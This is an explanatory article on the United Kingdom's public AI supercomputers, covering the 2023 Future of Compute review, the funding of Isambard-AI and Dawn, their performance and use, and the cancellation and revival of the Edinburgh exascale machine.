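# Public AI supercomputers in the United Kingdom: Isambard-AI, Dawn and the Edinburgh machine

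## The 2023 Future of Compute review and the shortage it found

The United Kingdom funds public artificial intelligence (AI) supercomputers so that university researchers, start-ups and government bodies can train, run and study AI models. The first two, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge, together formed the AI Research Resource (AIRR). A third project, a general-purpose machine for Edinburgh, lost its funding in August 2024 and got it back in June 2025. The programme goes back to an independent review of the country's computing power, delivered in March 2023 by a panel led by the AI researcher Zoubin Ghahramani. The panel concluded that Britain had fallen behind comparable countries and that its AI researchers had far too few of the chips they needed.

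### What a supercomputer does, and why it has two speeds

A supercomputer consists of thousands of computers, called nodes, joined by a fast network so that they can work together on one problem. It supplies compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models and to run scientific simulations.

A typical engineering or weather simulation divides a physical thing, such as the atmosphere or a jet engine, into small cells. It then calculates, in short time steps, how conditions in each cell change in response to neighbouring cells. Smaller cells make the simulation more accurate but require far more calculation. According to a case study in the UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023), Rolls-Royce wants to simulate a complete gas-turbine engine in operation, which takes a model of a trillion cells. Rounding errors can build up over many time steps, so simulations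 mostly use high-precision 64-bit numbers.

Training an AI model differs because the model is a huge set of adjustable numbers. The computer runs examples through the model, measures the error, adjusts the numbers to reduce it, and repeats. Most of the work is multiplying large grids of numbers, and 16 bits or fewer per number is usually precise enough. This suits accelerators, which are chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs), designed to do many calculations in parallel. For AI work they are orders of magnitude faster and more energy-efficient than ordinary processors.

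Engineers measure computing speed in flops, or calculations per second. A good smartphone can do about a trillion. A petaflop is a thousand trillion flops, and an exaflop is a thousand petaflops, or 10^18 flops. An exascale computer reaches at least one exaflop at high precision. The TOP500 list, the standard world ranking, is based on Linpack performance, the speed a machine achieves while solving an enormous system of equations at high precision. AI exaflops count low-precision calculations, which the chips can do much faster because they have special circuits for short numbers. The AI figure is also usually a theoretical maximum, while the Linpack figure is measured. Leonardo, a European machine in Italy, had a Linpack performance of 175 petaflops and an AI performance of 10 exaflops, 57 times as much. Both figures are legitimate, but one machine's AI figure can't be meaningfully compared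 with another's Linpack figure.

### The panel and its evidence

Rishi Sunak, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, launched the review on 13 June 2022. The UK government's *Chancellor launches review of UK's advanced computing at London Tech Week* listed three goals for it: to understand the country's compute needs over the next decade, to find cost-effective ways of giving researchers and industry internationally competitive access, and to work out what compute could contribute to the government's wider science and security strategy. Ghahramani was a professor at Cambridge and a vice president of research at Google. In September 2022 the government's *Independent expert panel appointed for Future of Compute Review* named four people to work with him: Anne Trefethen of Oxford, Graham Spittle of Edinburgh, Shaheen Sayed of the consultancy Accenture and Sue Daley of the trade body techUK.

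The report came out on 6 March 2023, when Sunak was prime minister. Its web page, the UK government's *Independent Review of the Future of Compute* (2022), has a banner crediting the report to Boris Johnson's government of 2019 to 2022, presumably because the page first went up in June 2022.

The panel issued a call for evidence and a survey on barriers to compute, collected usage figures from the directors of public facilities, and used the TOP500 lists and data from Hyperion, a market research firm. Many of the people who gave evidence stood to gain from more spending. The review's acknowledgements thank the heads of several public computing centres and executives of Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Atos and Amazon Web Services, all of which sell computing. The panel could not measure unmet demand directly because public facilities did not routinely collect data on unsuccessful applications.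 It said the evidence that the shortage was driving AI researchers out of academia and out of the country was anecdotal.

The hardware figures are more reliable. Britain's most powerful public machine was ARCHER2, the general-purpose national supercomputer in Edinburgh. In November 2022 it ranked 28th in the world, down six places from a year earlier, with a Linpack performance of about 20 petaflops. The top-ranked machine, Frontier in the United States, was 56 times as powerful. Britain as a whole ranked tenth, with 1.3% of the world's listed capacity; in 2005 it had been level with Japan, behind only the United States. Ranks fall quickly when a country stops buying new machines. ITPro's *Can the UK achieve AI sovereignty?* reported that ARCHER2 had slipped to 79th by the time the full Isambard-AI entered the list.

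For AI, the rank mattered less than the type of chip. Each ARCHER2 node had two ordinary processors and no GPUs. The computational scientist Peter Coveney and the science writer Roger Highfield called ARCHER2 and its predecessor "technological cul-de-sacs" for that reason in *The UK's lack of long-term vision on supercomputing does not compute* (2023). Some smaller university clusters did have GPUs. The panel counted 984 A100s, then Nvidia's standard high-end AI chip, across three sites. Leonardo had 14,000 and Perlmutter, an American public machine, had 6,000, though both also used them for other sciences. Meta was using 21,400 in 2022.

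The British machines were also full. Parts of a supercomputer are always idle between jobs, so average use above 80% is close to the practical maximum. ARCHER2 had averaged 88% since its launch, and the Cambridge service CSD3 had allocated all its computing time six months in advance.

Some researchers found the computing power they needed elsewhere. A team from Imperial College London and the AI company DeepMind used neural networks to approximate the equation that governs how electrons behave in molecules. The work took 850,000 GPU-hours on a German supercomputer. All 984 British A100s would have had to run nothing else for 36 days to supply as much. Another group, at University College London and King's College London, was training models on brain scans. It bought a few dozen accelerators and relied on free access to a supercomputer owned by Nvidia. Arrangements like these depended on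 goodwill. The panel also expected many of the EU machines then open to British researchers to be retired by 2027, with no British access to their successors.

### Ten recommendations, two of them for hardware at once

Eight of the panel's ten recommendations mainly concerned plans, people and rules. The panel wanted the government to publish a ten-year vision in 2023 and a roadmap by spring 2024, and to set up a national coordinating body. It also recommended wider use of compute among small firms, better access through the cloud, greener procurement, proper careers for technical staff, security guidance and more international partnerships. The other two recommendations were for immediate investment in machines.

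One recommendation was an exascale computer by 2026. The panel wanted it built in two phases, with at least 250 petaflops straight away, more than ten times ARCHER2, and compatible hardware within two years to take the total past one exaflop. It proposed phases because much British scientific software needed rewriting before it could exploit accelerators on that scale, so few programs would have been ready for a full-size machine on day one. The first phase would give programmers a system to practise on. The timetable was tight, since suppliers estimated about 18 months from contract to working machine and the directors of the facilities expected ARCHER2 to retire in 2025. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that funds research, already planned to deploy an exascale system by 2025 but had no money for it.

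The other was the AIRR, which was to have at least 3,000 top accelerators by summer 2023. The panel based that number on the existing British supply, competitors' purchases and the size of recent academic training runs. French researchers had trained the language model BLOOM on 384 A100s over four months; 3,000 such chips could in principle do the same work in about a fortnight. Any AI researcher in the country was to have access for small experiments, and larger projects would compete for bigger allocations. Since nobody could build a machine of that size in a few months, the panel suggested renting commercial cloud capacity in the meantime.

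The review recommended the AIRR as well as an exascale computer, which would itself be full of accelerators, mainly because AI researchers needed compute sooner. It estimated that the compute used in frontier AI training was doubling every five to six months. At that rate the requirement would grow at least 64-fold in three years, and the field would have changed greatly for AI researchers who waited until 2026. The most demanding simulation scientists also needed an exaflop at high precision, while AI researchers needed a few thousand accelerators of their own. The panel was also concerned that academics who depended on industrial partners for computing time lost some independence, with consequences for oversight and safety. It still wanted AI to be a "first-class use case" on the exascale machine, so the AIRR was a first step rather than a replacement.

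The request for 3,000 accelerators was modest, at about a seventh of what Meta already had. Added to the 984 A100s already in place, they would have roughly quadrupled the stock of high-end chips and let universities train serious models.

### The money announced in 2023

The first promise came nine days after the report, in the Budget of 15 March 2023, when the Chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, announced around £900 million for an exascale supercomputer and the AIRR together. The UK government's *Government commits up to £3.5 billion to future of tech and science* rounded this up to "around £1 billion" in its summary. An MP asked the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) whose budget the £900 million would come from, and when. In the written answer *ICT*, the science minister, George Freeman (2023), said that initial investments would start that year and that the spending was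 subject to business case approval, the government's test of whether a project justifies its cost. He did not name a budget or give a full timetable.

Coveney and Highfield welcomed the money but could not tell from the Budget whether the AI part was a separate facility or just a description of what a machine with GPUs can do. They estimated that an exascale computer would cost at least half a billion pounds, with as much again for software and support. By that estimate, £900 million would not quite have paid for the exascale machine alone. Later that year, UKRI's *Preferred location for new supercomputer announced* made clear that the AI part, the AIRR, was separate and that the exascale machine would probably go to Edinburgh, subject to a full business case.

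Further announcements followed in the autumn, and the sums in them are easy to count twice. In September, the UK government's *Bristol set to host UK's most powerful supercomputer to turbocharge AI innovation* presented Isambard-AI as a product of the £900 million. On 1 November, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the UK government's *Technology Secretary announces investment boost* raised funding for the AIRR to £300 million from "£100 million announced in March 2023", and allocated £225 million to Isambard-AI. The University of Bristol's *Unprecedented £225m investment to create UK's most powerful supercomputer in Bristol* (2023) makes clear that the £225 million is part of the £300 million. Three weeks later, the UK government's *Science, Innovation and Technology backed in Chancellor's 2023 Autumn Statement* (2023) announced £500 million over two years to expand the AIRR.

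| Announced in 2023 | Sum | Purpose | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 March | about £900m | Exascale machine and AIRR | Appears to include the AIRR's first £100m |
| 1 November | £300m | AIRR | £100m dates from March |
| 1 November | £225m | Isambard-AI | Wholly inside the £300m |
| 22 November | £500m over two years | Expansion of the AIRR | None apparent |

The four lines add up to more than £1.9 billion, or about £1.6 billion without the overlaps. Times Higher Education's *Autumn statement* reported the Treasury's total as "more than £1.5 billion", which fits the lower figure. If the AIRR's March share was £100 million, about £800 million remained for the exascale machine. That £800 million was a promise that still needed a business case, and a new government withdrew it in August 2024.

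### The objection that the review ignored governance

*Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review* supported the AIRR but called the report a missed opportunity. It criticised the panel for treating compute purely as something to buy more of, and for hardly asking who might do harm with it or how a government could tell. The response was written by Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Lennart Heim and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and Girish Sastry of OpenAI.

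They argued that compute is easier for a government to track than the data, algorithms and talent an AI system also needs, because compute is physical. Large stocks of chips sit in a few places, are easy to count and are hard to duplicate. The five worried most about the systems that took the most compute to train, so they thought a government could oversee the riskiest work by watching only the very largest uses of compute, and leave everyone else alone.

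They made four proposals. Under tiered access, researchers who wanted a large share of the AIRR would have to demonstrate responsible use or submit the system to outside review, while small users would not. Companies would report training runs above a very high threshold to the government, at first in a voluntary pilot and perhaps later under a licence. Firms that sell very large amounts of compute would have to check who their customers are, as banks do to prevent money laundering. The AIRR would give academics access to large models that private laboratories had already trained, so that universities could examine them without the expense of building their own.

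As owner of the AIRR, the government could have adopted tiered access on its own authority, but academic access also needed the laboratories' agreement. Tiered access would have addressed little of the danger the five described, because the largest training runs took place on private machines several times the size of the proposed AIRR. Reporting and customer checks would cover those machines, but the government would need either the companies' consent or a law to introduce them. The panel's own report illustrates, in another context, how better algorithms get more out of the same hardware, so a fixed compute threshold would also let through more capable models every year.

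The charge of neglect was largely fair. The review gave AI risk one paragraph, which suggested that the government could support research into ways of monitoring and verifying the use of compute. Elsewhere it proposed that public facilities let selected users work with private companies' models under controlled conditions, which is close to the fourth proposal and to what GovAI had urged in its evidence to the panel. Neither idea was among the ten recommendations.

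The government does not appear to have answered the five directly. In its AI regulation white paper, published the same month, it chose instead to regulate AI by the context of its use "rather than target specific technologies". In the consultation that followed, UKRI TAS Hub's *AI Regulation Proposals*, a response from a research programme on trustworthy autonomous systems, agreed that measuring compute was a potential tool for governing large general-purpose models. The government's eventual reply to the consultation, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, included a section on whether developers of highly capable general-purpose AI should have new responsibilities. In November 2023, the government gave priority access to its own machines to the Frontier AI Taskforce, the team it had set up to study the risks of the most advanced models.

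## Isambard-AI and Dawn: how they were built and who uses them

Dawn, the smaller of the two AIRR machines, appeared on the TOP500 list in November 2023. Bristol followed with a small first phase of Isambard-AI in 2024 and opened the full machine on 17 July 2025. Both teams installed their first hardware within weeks, but most researchers waited far longer to use it.

### Isambard-AI, a data centre in a car park

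Bristol got the larger machine mainly because it already had a site for one. In July 2023 the government was asking supercomputing centres for a site that could take a large AI machine within 12 months. The University of Bristol was then buying a smaller computer, Isambard 3, and had found a car park with up to 5 megawatts of power at the National Composites Centre, on a science park at the edge of the city. According to *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024), the university offered to host 3,000 GPUs, the minimum the review panel had asked for, but DSIT wanted as many as the power supply allowed. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) won the contract in mid-October, and with Nvidia it fitted 5,448 GPUs within the 5-megawatt limit.

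Isambard-AI uses Nvidia's GH200 chip, which joins an ordinary 72-core processor to an H100 GPU. Keeping the two so close together saves much of the energy that a computer normally uses to move data between them. Each node has four GH200s, and the machine has 1,362 nodes, according to the University of Bristol's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK’s fastest AI supercomputer*.

HPE supplied the data centre in prefabricated modules, with matching power and cooling equipment, so factory staff could work on the modules while builders prepared the ground. In a conventional project, engineers install the computers after the building is finished. Work on the concrete base began in late November 2023. Lorries delivered the first module in parts on 11 March 2024, and assembly took 24 hours. By 26 March the first phase, with 168 chips, was running and had repeated the speed tests it had passed in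 the factory. The location also saved time, because planning permission took eight weeks on the science park, compared with at least six months in the city centre.

Those 168 chips were only 3% of the total. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues expected the other 5,280, in a second, larger module, to be running by the end of 2024. The full machine opened 21 months after the contract instead of the planned 12. That is still quick for a public project of this size, but much slower than the two-week installation of the first phase suggested.

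Space was nearly as limited as power. The plot measured about 550 square metres, roughly two tennis courts, so the team chose HPE cabinets that hold 440 GPUs each. Air can't cool chips packed that densely, so liquid runs through metal plates on the chips. The water feeding the system can be as warm as 32°C, so the team expected to need chillers only about 2% of the time. It aimed to keep cooling and other overheads below 10% of the electricity the computers use. The machine could also heat nearby buildings, though in 2024 this was only an intention.

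insideHPC's *£225M HPE-NVIDIA ‘Isambard-AI’ Supercomputer Launched in UK* (2025) called the 5,400-chip machine the fourth greenest in the world. That place belongs to the 168-chip first phase, which TOP500 (2026) still had fourth for energy efficiency in June 2026. TOP500 has no power reading for the full machine, and it can't rank a machine's efficiency without one.

The £225 million usually given as the price of Isambard-AI also doesn't cover the full cost of the service. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues put the hardware and its housing at over £200 million, and the whole service, including electricity and staff, at over £300 million across five to six years. If the machine is busy 85% of the time, £300 million works out at about £1.20 to £1.50 per GPU-hour.

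### Dawn, and what Cambridge has added since

The University of Cambridge designed Dawn with Intel, Dell and the UK Atomic Energy Authority. It has 1,024 Intel accelerators in liquid-cooled Dell servers. Intel reported that installation took less than four weeks and that the project went from concept to first Linpack run in under six months. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) puts the first stage of the AIRR at £250 million. Subtracting Isambard-AI's £225 million leaves £25 million, a rough indication of Dawn's scale but not its price.

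Dawn's Linpack performance was 19.46 petaflops, about the same as ARCHER2's. TOP500's *Dawn* gives the machine's theoretical maximum as 53.85 petaflops, so the run reached only 36% of it. Isambard-AI later reached 78% of its own maximum. A hurried first run may explain some of the gap, but Dawn's score on the list was still the same two years later.

Few people could use Dawn at first. In July 2024, eight months after it entered the rankings, a limited early-access service was using about 400 of its accelerators. All 1,024 were in service by July 2025, when the AIRR formally opened. Neither Dawn nor Isambard-AI had gained any chips by April 2026, when the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave Parliament these figures in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

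When the University of Cambridge announced Dawn in 2023, it described the machine as a first phase and hoped for a second in 2024 with ten times the performance, but no such machine arrived that year. In January 2026, the UK government's *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful* (2026) announced £36 million to increase AIRR capacity at Cambridge sixfold by spring 2026. Dell would again supply the servers, but the accelerators would come from AMD, Nvidia's main rival in high-end GPUs.

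The result is Zenith, which runs beside Dawn and has its own login system. It officially launched in June 2026, but the University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide* dates the start of early access to August, so the first users arrived after the spring deadline. Two programmes paid for it, the AIRR and the National Compute Resource, which may be why it has two entries on the TOP500 list. Capacity reported them at 67th and 68th in June 2026. TOP500 lists the lower-ranked entry at 34.77 petaflops, so the two together reach at least 69.5 petaflops, about 3.6 times Dawn's score. The government did not say whether "sixfold" referred to Linpack, AI exaflops or something else, and an AI measure would probably favour the newer chips.

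Cambridge has also worked with the UK Atomic Energy Authority on Sunrise, a machine for fusion research. Isambard-AI's designers prioritised AI, whereas the University of Cambridge's *Zenith* describes Zenith as a machine for combining simulation with AI, for example in climate science.

### What "21 AI exaflops" means

Bristol rates Isambard-AI at 21 AI exaflops, which is 97 times the 216.5 petaflops that TOP500 lists for its Linpack performance.

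Isambard-AI's headline figure of 21 exaflops works out to 3.85 petaflops for each of its 5,448 GH200 chips. Nvidia advertises a maximum of 3.96 petaflops for the GPU inside each chip. The headline figure is therefore Nvidia's maximum multiplied by the number of chips and rounded down, not a measurement taken on the machine.

Nvidia's maximum assumes 8-bit numbers and sparsity, a shortcut for models in which half the numbers, in a fixed pattern, are zero. The chip skips the multiplications by zero, but Nvidia counts them as done. Most training doesn't use this shortcut, and without it the maximum for the whole machine is about 10.8 exaflops. With 16-bit numbers, which are still common in training, the maximum halves again to 5.4. Real programs get less than that, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

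Lockwood notes in *Isambard AI* that the Linpack run used 1,260 of the 1,362 nodes. This lowered the Linpack figure and accounts for a factor of 1.08 in the ratio. The run also reached only 78% of those nodes' theoretical maximum, which accounts for another factor of 1.29. The remaining factor of about 70 comes from using short numbers and sparsity instead of 64-bit arithmetic.

The chemistry calculation that Imperial College London and DeepMind ran in Germany would have occupied all of Britain's public A100s for 36 days. Isambard-AI can supply the same number of GPU-hours in six and a half days, and each of its GPUs is faster than an A100.

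### Three makes of chip and the software they need

Nvidia, Intel and AMD each have their own programming tools, called CUDA, oneAPI and ROCm. A program written directly in CUDA won't run on Dawn or Zenith until somebody translates it. Most AI researchers avoid the problem by writing in PyTorch, a free library that turns general instructions into commands for whichever chip is present.

How much a PyTorch program has to change to run on another machine depends on the chips. A program has to name the type of chip it will run on, and AMD's version of PyTorch accepts Nvidia's label, "cuda". Cambridge's guide to Zenith says that code written for Nvidia GPUs therefore "generally runs unchanged". Intel's chips have their own label, so moving a program from Isambard-AI to Dawn means at least editing it, and often finding substitutes for add-ons that exist only for Nvidia. On Zenith, however, PyTorch's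 standard tool for starting a job on many GPUs works only within a single node of eight, so larger jobs have to be started another way.

Isambard-AI's ordinary processors use the Arm design, while most servers use x86. Python code usually runs on either, but programs compiled for x86 must be rebuilt for Arm. The machine's original login computers were x86, so users would have prepared software on one type of processor and run it on another. The Bristol team converted some of the Arm nodes into login computers to avoid this.

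When he announced the AMD chips, Narayan presented the variety as a strength because it would make the country less dependent on any one supplier. That is a reasonable policy for the state, but it burdens researchers who have to adapt their code, especially small teams without a software engineer.

### Falling down the rankings at a constant speed

| TOP500 list | Isambard-AI (full machine) | Dawn |
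|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | not yet built | 40th |
| June 2024 | not yet built | 51st |
| November 2024 | not yet listed | 65th |
| June 2025 | 11th | 82nd |
| November 2025 | 11th | 92nd |
| November 2026 | 15th | 117th |

Both machines are as fast as before, but each drops a place whenever a faster one joins the list. At least three of the four that passed Isambard-AI in the year to November 2026 were new. The Chinese machine LineShine entered at number one in June (TOP500, *LineShine Debuts at No. 1*). In November an American machine called Lux entered at 14th, immediately above Isambard-AI (Roach, 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*). The third, a South Korean machine, entered at 12th with 342.6 petaflops. It is bigger than Isambard-AI but uses the same Nvidia chip and HPE design (翁, 2026, *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*).

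Dawn has fallen faster because the middle of the list is more crowded, and a modest new machine can overtake it. These losses came while few new machines were joining the list. Only 27 joined in November 2026, which TOP500 (2026) called the lowest number ever recorded.

The list also ranks both machines higher than they would stand among all AI computers, because companies rarely submit their AI data centres. 翁 cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world has AI computing power equal to more than 15 million H100s. Isambard-AI's 5,448 are less than 0.04% of that. Fifteenth place fairly describes its standing among listed scientific computers, but shows very little about how Britain's public supply compares with what AI companies use.

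### Who uses them, and what the evaluation found

Scientists, public bodies, start-ups and small firms in Britain can use both machines free of charge. Isambard-AI's designers expected many users to be new to supercomputing. On a traditional machine, users log in through a text terminal and submit jobs to a queue. Bristol set out to let people sign in through a web page with their university password and work in a notebook, a browser document that runs code as they write it. Start-ups can also get time through Sovereign AI, the government's fund for British AI companies, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*.

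In November 2026 the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), by then responsible for the AIRR, published a baseline evaluation by the consultants London Economics. It covered the AIRR's set-up and first period of operation and included a survey of users. Salmon writes that the consultants judged the AIRR a success "in no uncertain terms". Universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects at 43 institutions. The vast majority of those surveyed said the benefits outweighed the time and resources they had spent getting access. Around two-fifths of users said access had led to new products, services or other innovations. The consultants also found that staff had gained skills and that universities and companies were working together more easily.

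The project count is the most reliable of these results, although sources differ even on that. In January 2026 the government said Dawn alone had supported more than 350 projects. If both totals counted the same thing, Isambard-AI would have hosted hardly any projects despite having five times as many chips, so the definitions or the periods probably differ.

The two-fifths figure is harder to interpret because the survey covered only people who received computing time, with no comparison group to show what they would have done without it. Some would have bought time from a cloud company or borrowed it abroad, as the team from Imperial and DeepMind did. Others might have done the same work more slowly on a university cluster. The projects that won time were presumably among the more promising ones, and some would have produced something new on any adequate machine. "Innovations, products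 or services" is also a broad category, which could include anything from new research code to a medical device on sale. Salmon gives neither the number of people who answered nor the response rate, and satisfied users may have been more likely to reply. A better test would compare projects that narrowly won time with projects that narrowly missed it, a year or two later.

The companion report has the same difficulty. Its central estimate is that Britain's public investments in AI compute return six pounds for every pound spent, but any such ratio depends on an assumption about what would have happened without the money. For machines that fully opened only in July 2025, most of the economic return must still be a forecast.

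London Economics called the speed of the set-up "remarkable" compared with the several years that government infrastructure usually takes. That description is fair for the construction but less so for access to Dawn.

Capacity met demand during the period the consultants studied, but they saw signs that this was ending, particularly because Sovereign AI had begun to allocate time to start-ups. The consultancy Technopolis estimated in another report for BIST that national facilities meet about 15% of British demand for advanced compute, and just under a third of demand in universities. It cautioned that existing users of national machines were probably over-represented in its survey, so the true shares may be lower.

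There is less evidence about the research itself. In its January announcement, the government said scientists were using Dawn to develop tools for personalised cancer vaccines. The tools predict which parts of a tumour the immune system should attack, and the government said only that they "could speed up" the vaccines. In its launch notice for Zenith, Cambridge mentions cancer models on the scale of the National Health Service, which researchers are "beginning to build", and IceNet, an AI system that forecasts Arctic sea ice. IceNet's developers published their first version in 2021, two years before Dawn existed, so Dawn could have contributed only to later improvements. In Bristol, McIntosh-Smith and colleagues named AI safety and trustworthiness as a priority for Isambard-AI.

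If demand outgrows the machines, Bristol can't expand much just by adding chips. Its engineers sized Isambard-AI to use all the power the university had available in 2023 and built it on a small plot, so a much larger machine would need a new electricity supply and probably a new site.

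## The Edinburgh supercomputer: cancelled in 2024, funded again in 2025

On 9 October 2023 the government named the University of Edinburgh as its preferred site for the exascale computer that the 2023 review had recommended. *Edinburgh to lead new era of UK supercomputing* (2023), published by EPCC, the university's supercomputing centre, described a machine 50 times faster than any in the country, whose first phase was due to start being installed in 2025. EPCC would run it in a new £31 million wing of its data centre, which the university had built under a regional investment programme. The machine was expected to cost about £800 million, most of the £900 million in the March 2023 Budget.

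Labour won the July 2024 general election. In August, the BBC's *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans* reported that the new government had dropped the £800 million for Edinburgh and another £500 million that the Conservatives had promised for expanding the AIRR. The £300 million for Isambard-AI and Dawn survived because, The Herald reported, the government had already distributed it. In September, UKRI described the exascale project as "paused, not cancelled", but the project had no money or date.

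### What "unfunded" meant

DSIT said the previous government had promised the £1.3 billion without ever putting it in the department's budget. The Treasury sets departmental budgets for several years at a time, in spending reviews. Between reviews, a Chancellor can announce a project without providing extra money, leaving the department to fund it from its existing budget or its next settlement. A large project then needs an approved business case before anyone can sign a contract. In 2023, departmental budgets ran only to March 2025. Installation in Edinburgh was due to begin in 2025, so most of the bill would probably have fallen after those budgets ended.

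The project had not passed the later steps either. In March 2024 Andrew Griffith, then the Conservative science minister, told Parliament that the government had committed £900 million to exascale and the AIRR. He could tie only £300 million of this to actual machines, those in Bristol and Cambridge. In April his colleague Saqib Bhatti said the government was still sounding out the market. On 25 July, about a week before the news broke, the Labour minister Feryal Clark said the programme still needed business case approvals.

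Griffith, by then in opposition, rejected the word "unfunded". He argued in a Commons debate that the money was to come from UKRI, which receives nearly £9 billion a year, and that the previous Secretary of State had told UKRI's chief executive in writing that the machine was a priority (Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Debates between Dawn Butler and Andrew Griffith*, 2024). Griffith had also told the BBC that officials expected DSIT to underspend its budget that year.

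According to Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024), Peter Kyle, the Labour Secretary of State, told a House of Lords committee in November that the project "did not exist in the first place", because nobody had been able to show him a DSIT document confirming the funding. Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2025) records that the Conservative MP Alan Mak called the project "fully funded" in May 2025, and that Kyle replied that the Treasury had not sent his department any letter committing the money.

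These accounts are easier to reconcile than either man suggested. Griffith's letter went from a minister to UKRI, while the letter Kyle looked for would have gone from the Treasury to DSIT. Clark wrote in September 2024 that the Budget had announced the project "but no new funding was allocated for it", which is consistent with a plan to fund it from UKRI's existing money. £800 million over five years is £160 million a year, less than 2% of what UKRI receives.

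But UKRI had little to spare. The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, found in *DSIT's investment in research infrastructure* (2026) that from November 2023 to July 2025 UKRI did not let any project in its main infrastructure fund bring spending forward, because it had to keep within its overall budget. An underspend at DSIT in a single year would not have solved this, because Edinburgh would have needed funding for several years.

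Kyle was therefore right that the project had no money of its own, but it did exist, with a site, officials preparing a business case and talks with suppliers. The lack of an allocation did not settle what to do next, and Kyle himself listed three options: cutting £800 million or more from other DSIT programmes, carrying on as though the money existed, or asking the Treasury for it. The National Audit Office attributes the cancellation to "short-term affordability challenges". Ian Chapman, who became UKRI's chief executive a year after the cancellation, similarly said in the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that UKRI had written a business case but there was not enough fiscal headroom to proceed.

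### The arguments over the cancellation

The government justified the decision by pointing to the wider public finances. UKTN's *Labour shelves £1.3bn Tory-pledged AI compute projects* reported it alongside Chancellor Rachel Reeves's statement, made the same week, that her predecessors had left £22 billion of unfunded spending plans. She was also cancelling hospital and railway projects. Without new money, DSIT could have kept the supercomputer only by taking funds from other research.

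An unnamed senior official gave the Financial Times another reason, saying the machine made "little strategic sense" because it was meant for scientific simulation more than for AI. The Herald repeated the remark but pointed out that a supercomputer can do both. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the decision, because the £500 million that ministers dropped at the same time was entirely for AI.

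Angus Robertson, a minister in the Scottish Government, told the paper that Labour "don't seem to get how AI works" and that the machine's output was central to AI development. This was a weaker argument than he could have made. Under the 2023 review's plan, the AIRR, not the exascale machine, was to meet AI researchers' most urgent needs. Scientists who run very large simulations had the most to lose from the Edinburgh cancellation, and they had no comparable machine in Britain to use instead.

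Two advocates for those scientists, Coveney and Highfield (2024), blamed both governments in *The UK can’t continue its shambolic stop-go approach to supercomputing*. They wrote that the Conservative plans were underfunded and that it had never been clear where all the money would come from. The United States, China, Japan and others, they complained, had spent more than a decade preparing for exascale, while Britain had announced a machine and then withdrawn it. They wanted a plan lasting decades that also covered software and the training of specialists. They rejected commercial cloud computing as a substitute because of power, cost and the confidentiality of national data. They also criticised the previous government for limiting simulation researchers' access to Isambard-AI as if GPUs were useful only for AI, a restriction that did more harm once the Edinburgh machine was cancelled.

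John Womersley, a former head of a research council and by then an adviser to the university, made a more qualified objection. He told Times Higher Education that people in Edinburgh had known the project was not "nailed down" but had expected it to go ahead. He compared the decision to the cancellation of the northern leg of the HS2 railway and said it showed that the Treasury was in charge. But he also warned against spending too much on the very largest machines, saying that for every problem that needs an exascale computer, ten need a tenth of its capability and a hundred need a hundredth.

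Taken literally, Womersley's figures mean that problems of each size need the same total amount of computing, since ten problems at a tenth of the size add up to one large one. That supports buying a range of machines, including a large one, but not the August decision, which cancelled the largest machine and funded no smaller ones in its place.

### Up to £750 million for a machine of no stated size

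Reeves revived the project on 11 June 2025, ten months after the cancellation. The UK government's *Scotland to host UK’s national supercomputer as Chancellor confirms £750 million investment* promised up to £750 million, this time in a spending review. The rest of the wider plan was a separate £1 billion for the AIRR, which the Prime Minister had announced two days earlier. Computer Weekly's *UK government recommits to Edinburgh supercomputer plan with £750m funding pledge* called the new project "very similar" to the old one and noted that there were no firm details of its capacity. DSIT and UKRI were to choose a size that was good value for money and suited the machine's users.

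The machine's purpose had narrowed. In 2023, ministers listed AI safety first among the uses for the exascale machine. In July 2025 the science minister, Lord Vallance, described its replacement as the successor to ARCHER2 and added that exascale computing is "not necessarily for AI" (Parallel Parliament, *University of Edinburgh*, 2025). The new machine will still run AI programs, but the AIRR is now the main resource for AI.

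| | 2023 project | 2025 project |
|---|---|---|
| Money | About £800m, with no new allocation | Up to £750m, in the 2025 Spending Review |
| Main purpose | Simulation and AI | Simulation and AI, as successor to ARCHER2 |
| Size | Exascale, 50 times any existing British machine | Left open in 2025; about 50 times ARCHER2 according to EPCC in 2026 |
| Date | First phase of installation from 2025 | Switch-on in December 2027, researchers in early 2028 |

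The £750 million for the new project covers building the system and running it for five years, with a contingency. In an October 2025 notice to suppliers, UKRI estimated that the machine itself would cost £300 million to £330 million including VAT, less than half the total (Cabinet Office, 2025). The 2023 announcements gave no such breakdown of the £800 million, so the new project is not necessarily £50 million cheaper.

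A figure for the machine's speed came in June 2026, a year after the funding, when EPCC's *UK’s £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh* (2026) said it would do at least a billion billion calculations a second, about 50 times as many as ARCHER2. Fifty times ARCHER2's rounded speed of 20 million billion calculations a second is 10^18, the exascale threshold. Using ARCHER2's measured speed of 19.5 petaflops instead gives 975 petaflops, just short of the threshold. EPCC did not say whether it meant Linpack performance.

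Other official statements are more cautious. The National Audit Office wrote in March 2026 that the machine would reach exascale only in the best case. Two weeks before EPCC's announcement, Chapman told MPs that he could not give a figure until UKRI had bought the hardware, and promised only a place in the world's top 50. Isambard-AI was 15th in November 2026 with about a fifth of an exaflop, so the new machine could rank in the top 50 and still be far slower than EPCC promised.

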